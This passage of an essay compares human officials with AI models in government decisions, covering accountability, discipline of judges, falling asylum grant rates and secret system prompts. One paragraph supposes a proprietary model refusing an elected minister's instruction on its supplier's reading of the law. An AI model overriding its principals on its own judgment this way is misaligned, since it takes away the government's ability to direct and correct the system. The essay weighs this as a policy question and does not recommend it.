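Officials can testify under oath, as they did in the grants case, but since *United States v. Morgan* (1941), American courts have generally refused to let people question them about how they reached a decision unless there is strong evidence of bad faith. Judges have even more protection. A federal court ruled that a judge accused of leaving an entire ruling to AI could not be sued, according to *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* in Tom's Hardware.

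When an agency uses a proprietary model, a court can still question the officials who chose it, wrote its prompt and relied on its output. The court may have more trouble getting evidence from the supplier's engineers, especially if they work abroad. Accountability suffers most when no official has read the file, because then nobody can testify about why the evidence justified the decision.

Another advantage of officials is that they can be disciplined, though often slowly. David Daugherty, a judge who heard disability appeals in West Virginia, approved 1,280 of the 1,284 cases he decided in the 2010 fiscal year. In 2017, he pleaded guilty to taking bribes from a lawyer and was sentenced to four years in prison. An agency can withdraw a faulty model much faster than it can discipline a judge. But if the model is proprietary and the agency has no alternative, the agency must wait for the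 supplier to fix it. Voters can remove a government for choosing a bad model about as easily as for tolerating bad officials.

An official can also refuse an unlawful order or warn the public about it. This protection is far from complete, since Robodebt continued for years after lawyers and a tribunal member had objected. But an unlawful policy usually needs many people to carry it out, any of whom might object, and a minister who uses a model needs the cooperation of fewer people.

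Models refuse some requests too, but the company that trains a proprietary model has a large say in which ones. If the model refused a minister's instruction, a private company would be obstructing an elected government based on its own view of the law. If the company later retrained the model to comply, claimants would lose a protection without hearing about it.

Officials can freely refuse only if they can keep their jobs afterwards. American immigration judges work for the Justice Department, which has dismissed many of them since President Trump returned to office. TRAC (2026) reports that 279 have resigned or lost their jobs and that most of the judges who stayed now deny asylum more often. In June 2026, judges denied 94 per cent of asylum cases. *It's Nearly Impossible to Get Asylum in Chicago Immigration Court* (Fitzpatrick, Cardona-Maguigad and Chen) reports that Chicago's approval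 rate fell from 14.6 per cent last year to 3.3 per cent so far this year. The department fired Chicago's assistant chief immigration judge in July 2025 and has been advertising jobs as a "deportation judge".

TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) reports that the national asylum grant rate fell from 38.2 per cent in August 2024 to 19.2 per cent a year later. Pressure on judges explains only part of this decline, which the report says began under President Biden. Changes in the law and in who applies may also have contributed.

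Still, these figures weaken the claim that people's mistakes are less uniform than a model's. Judges who deny 94 per cent of cases have much less room to disagree than the Miami judges did before 2007. Their noise may have fallen while their shared bias grew. If so, a second hearing before a different judge would help an applicant much less.

Scholars who studied the earlier inconsistency were wary of forcing judges to agree. Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* reports that the immigration lawyer Stephen Legomsky advised against drastic responses. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues decided against recommending quotas and preferred better training and more independent appeals, which could reduce noise and leave judges free to rule against the government.

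A government that wanted a model to recommend more refusals could change the system prompt in an afternoon, without dismissing anyone. If the prompt were secret, the first sign of the change might be a rise in refusals months later.
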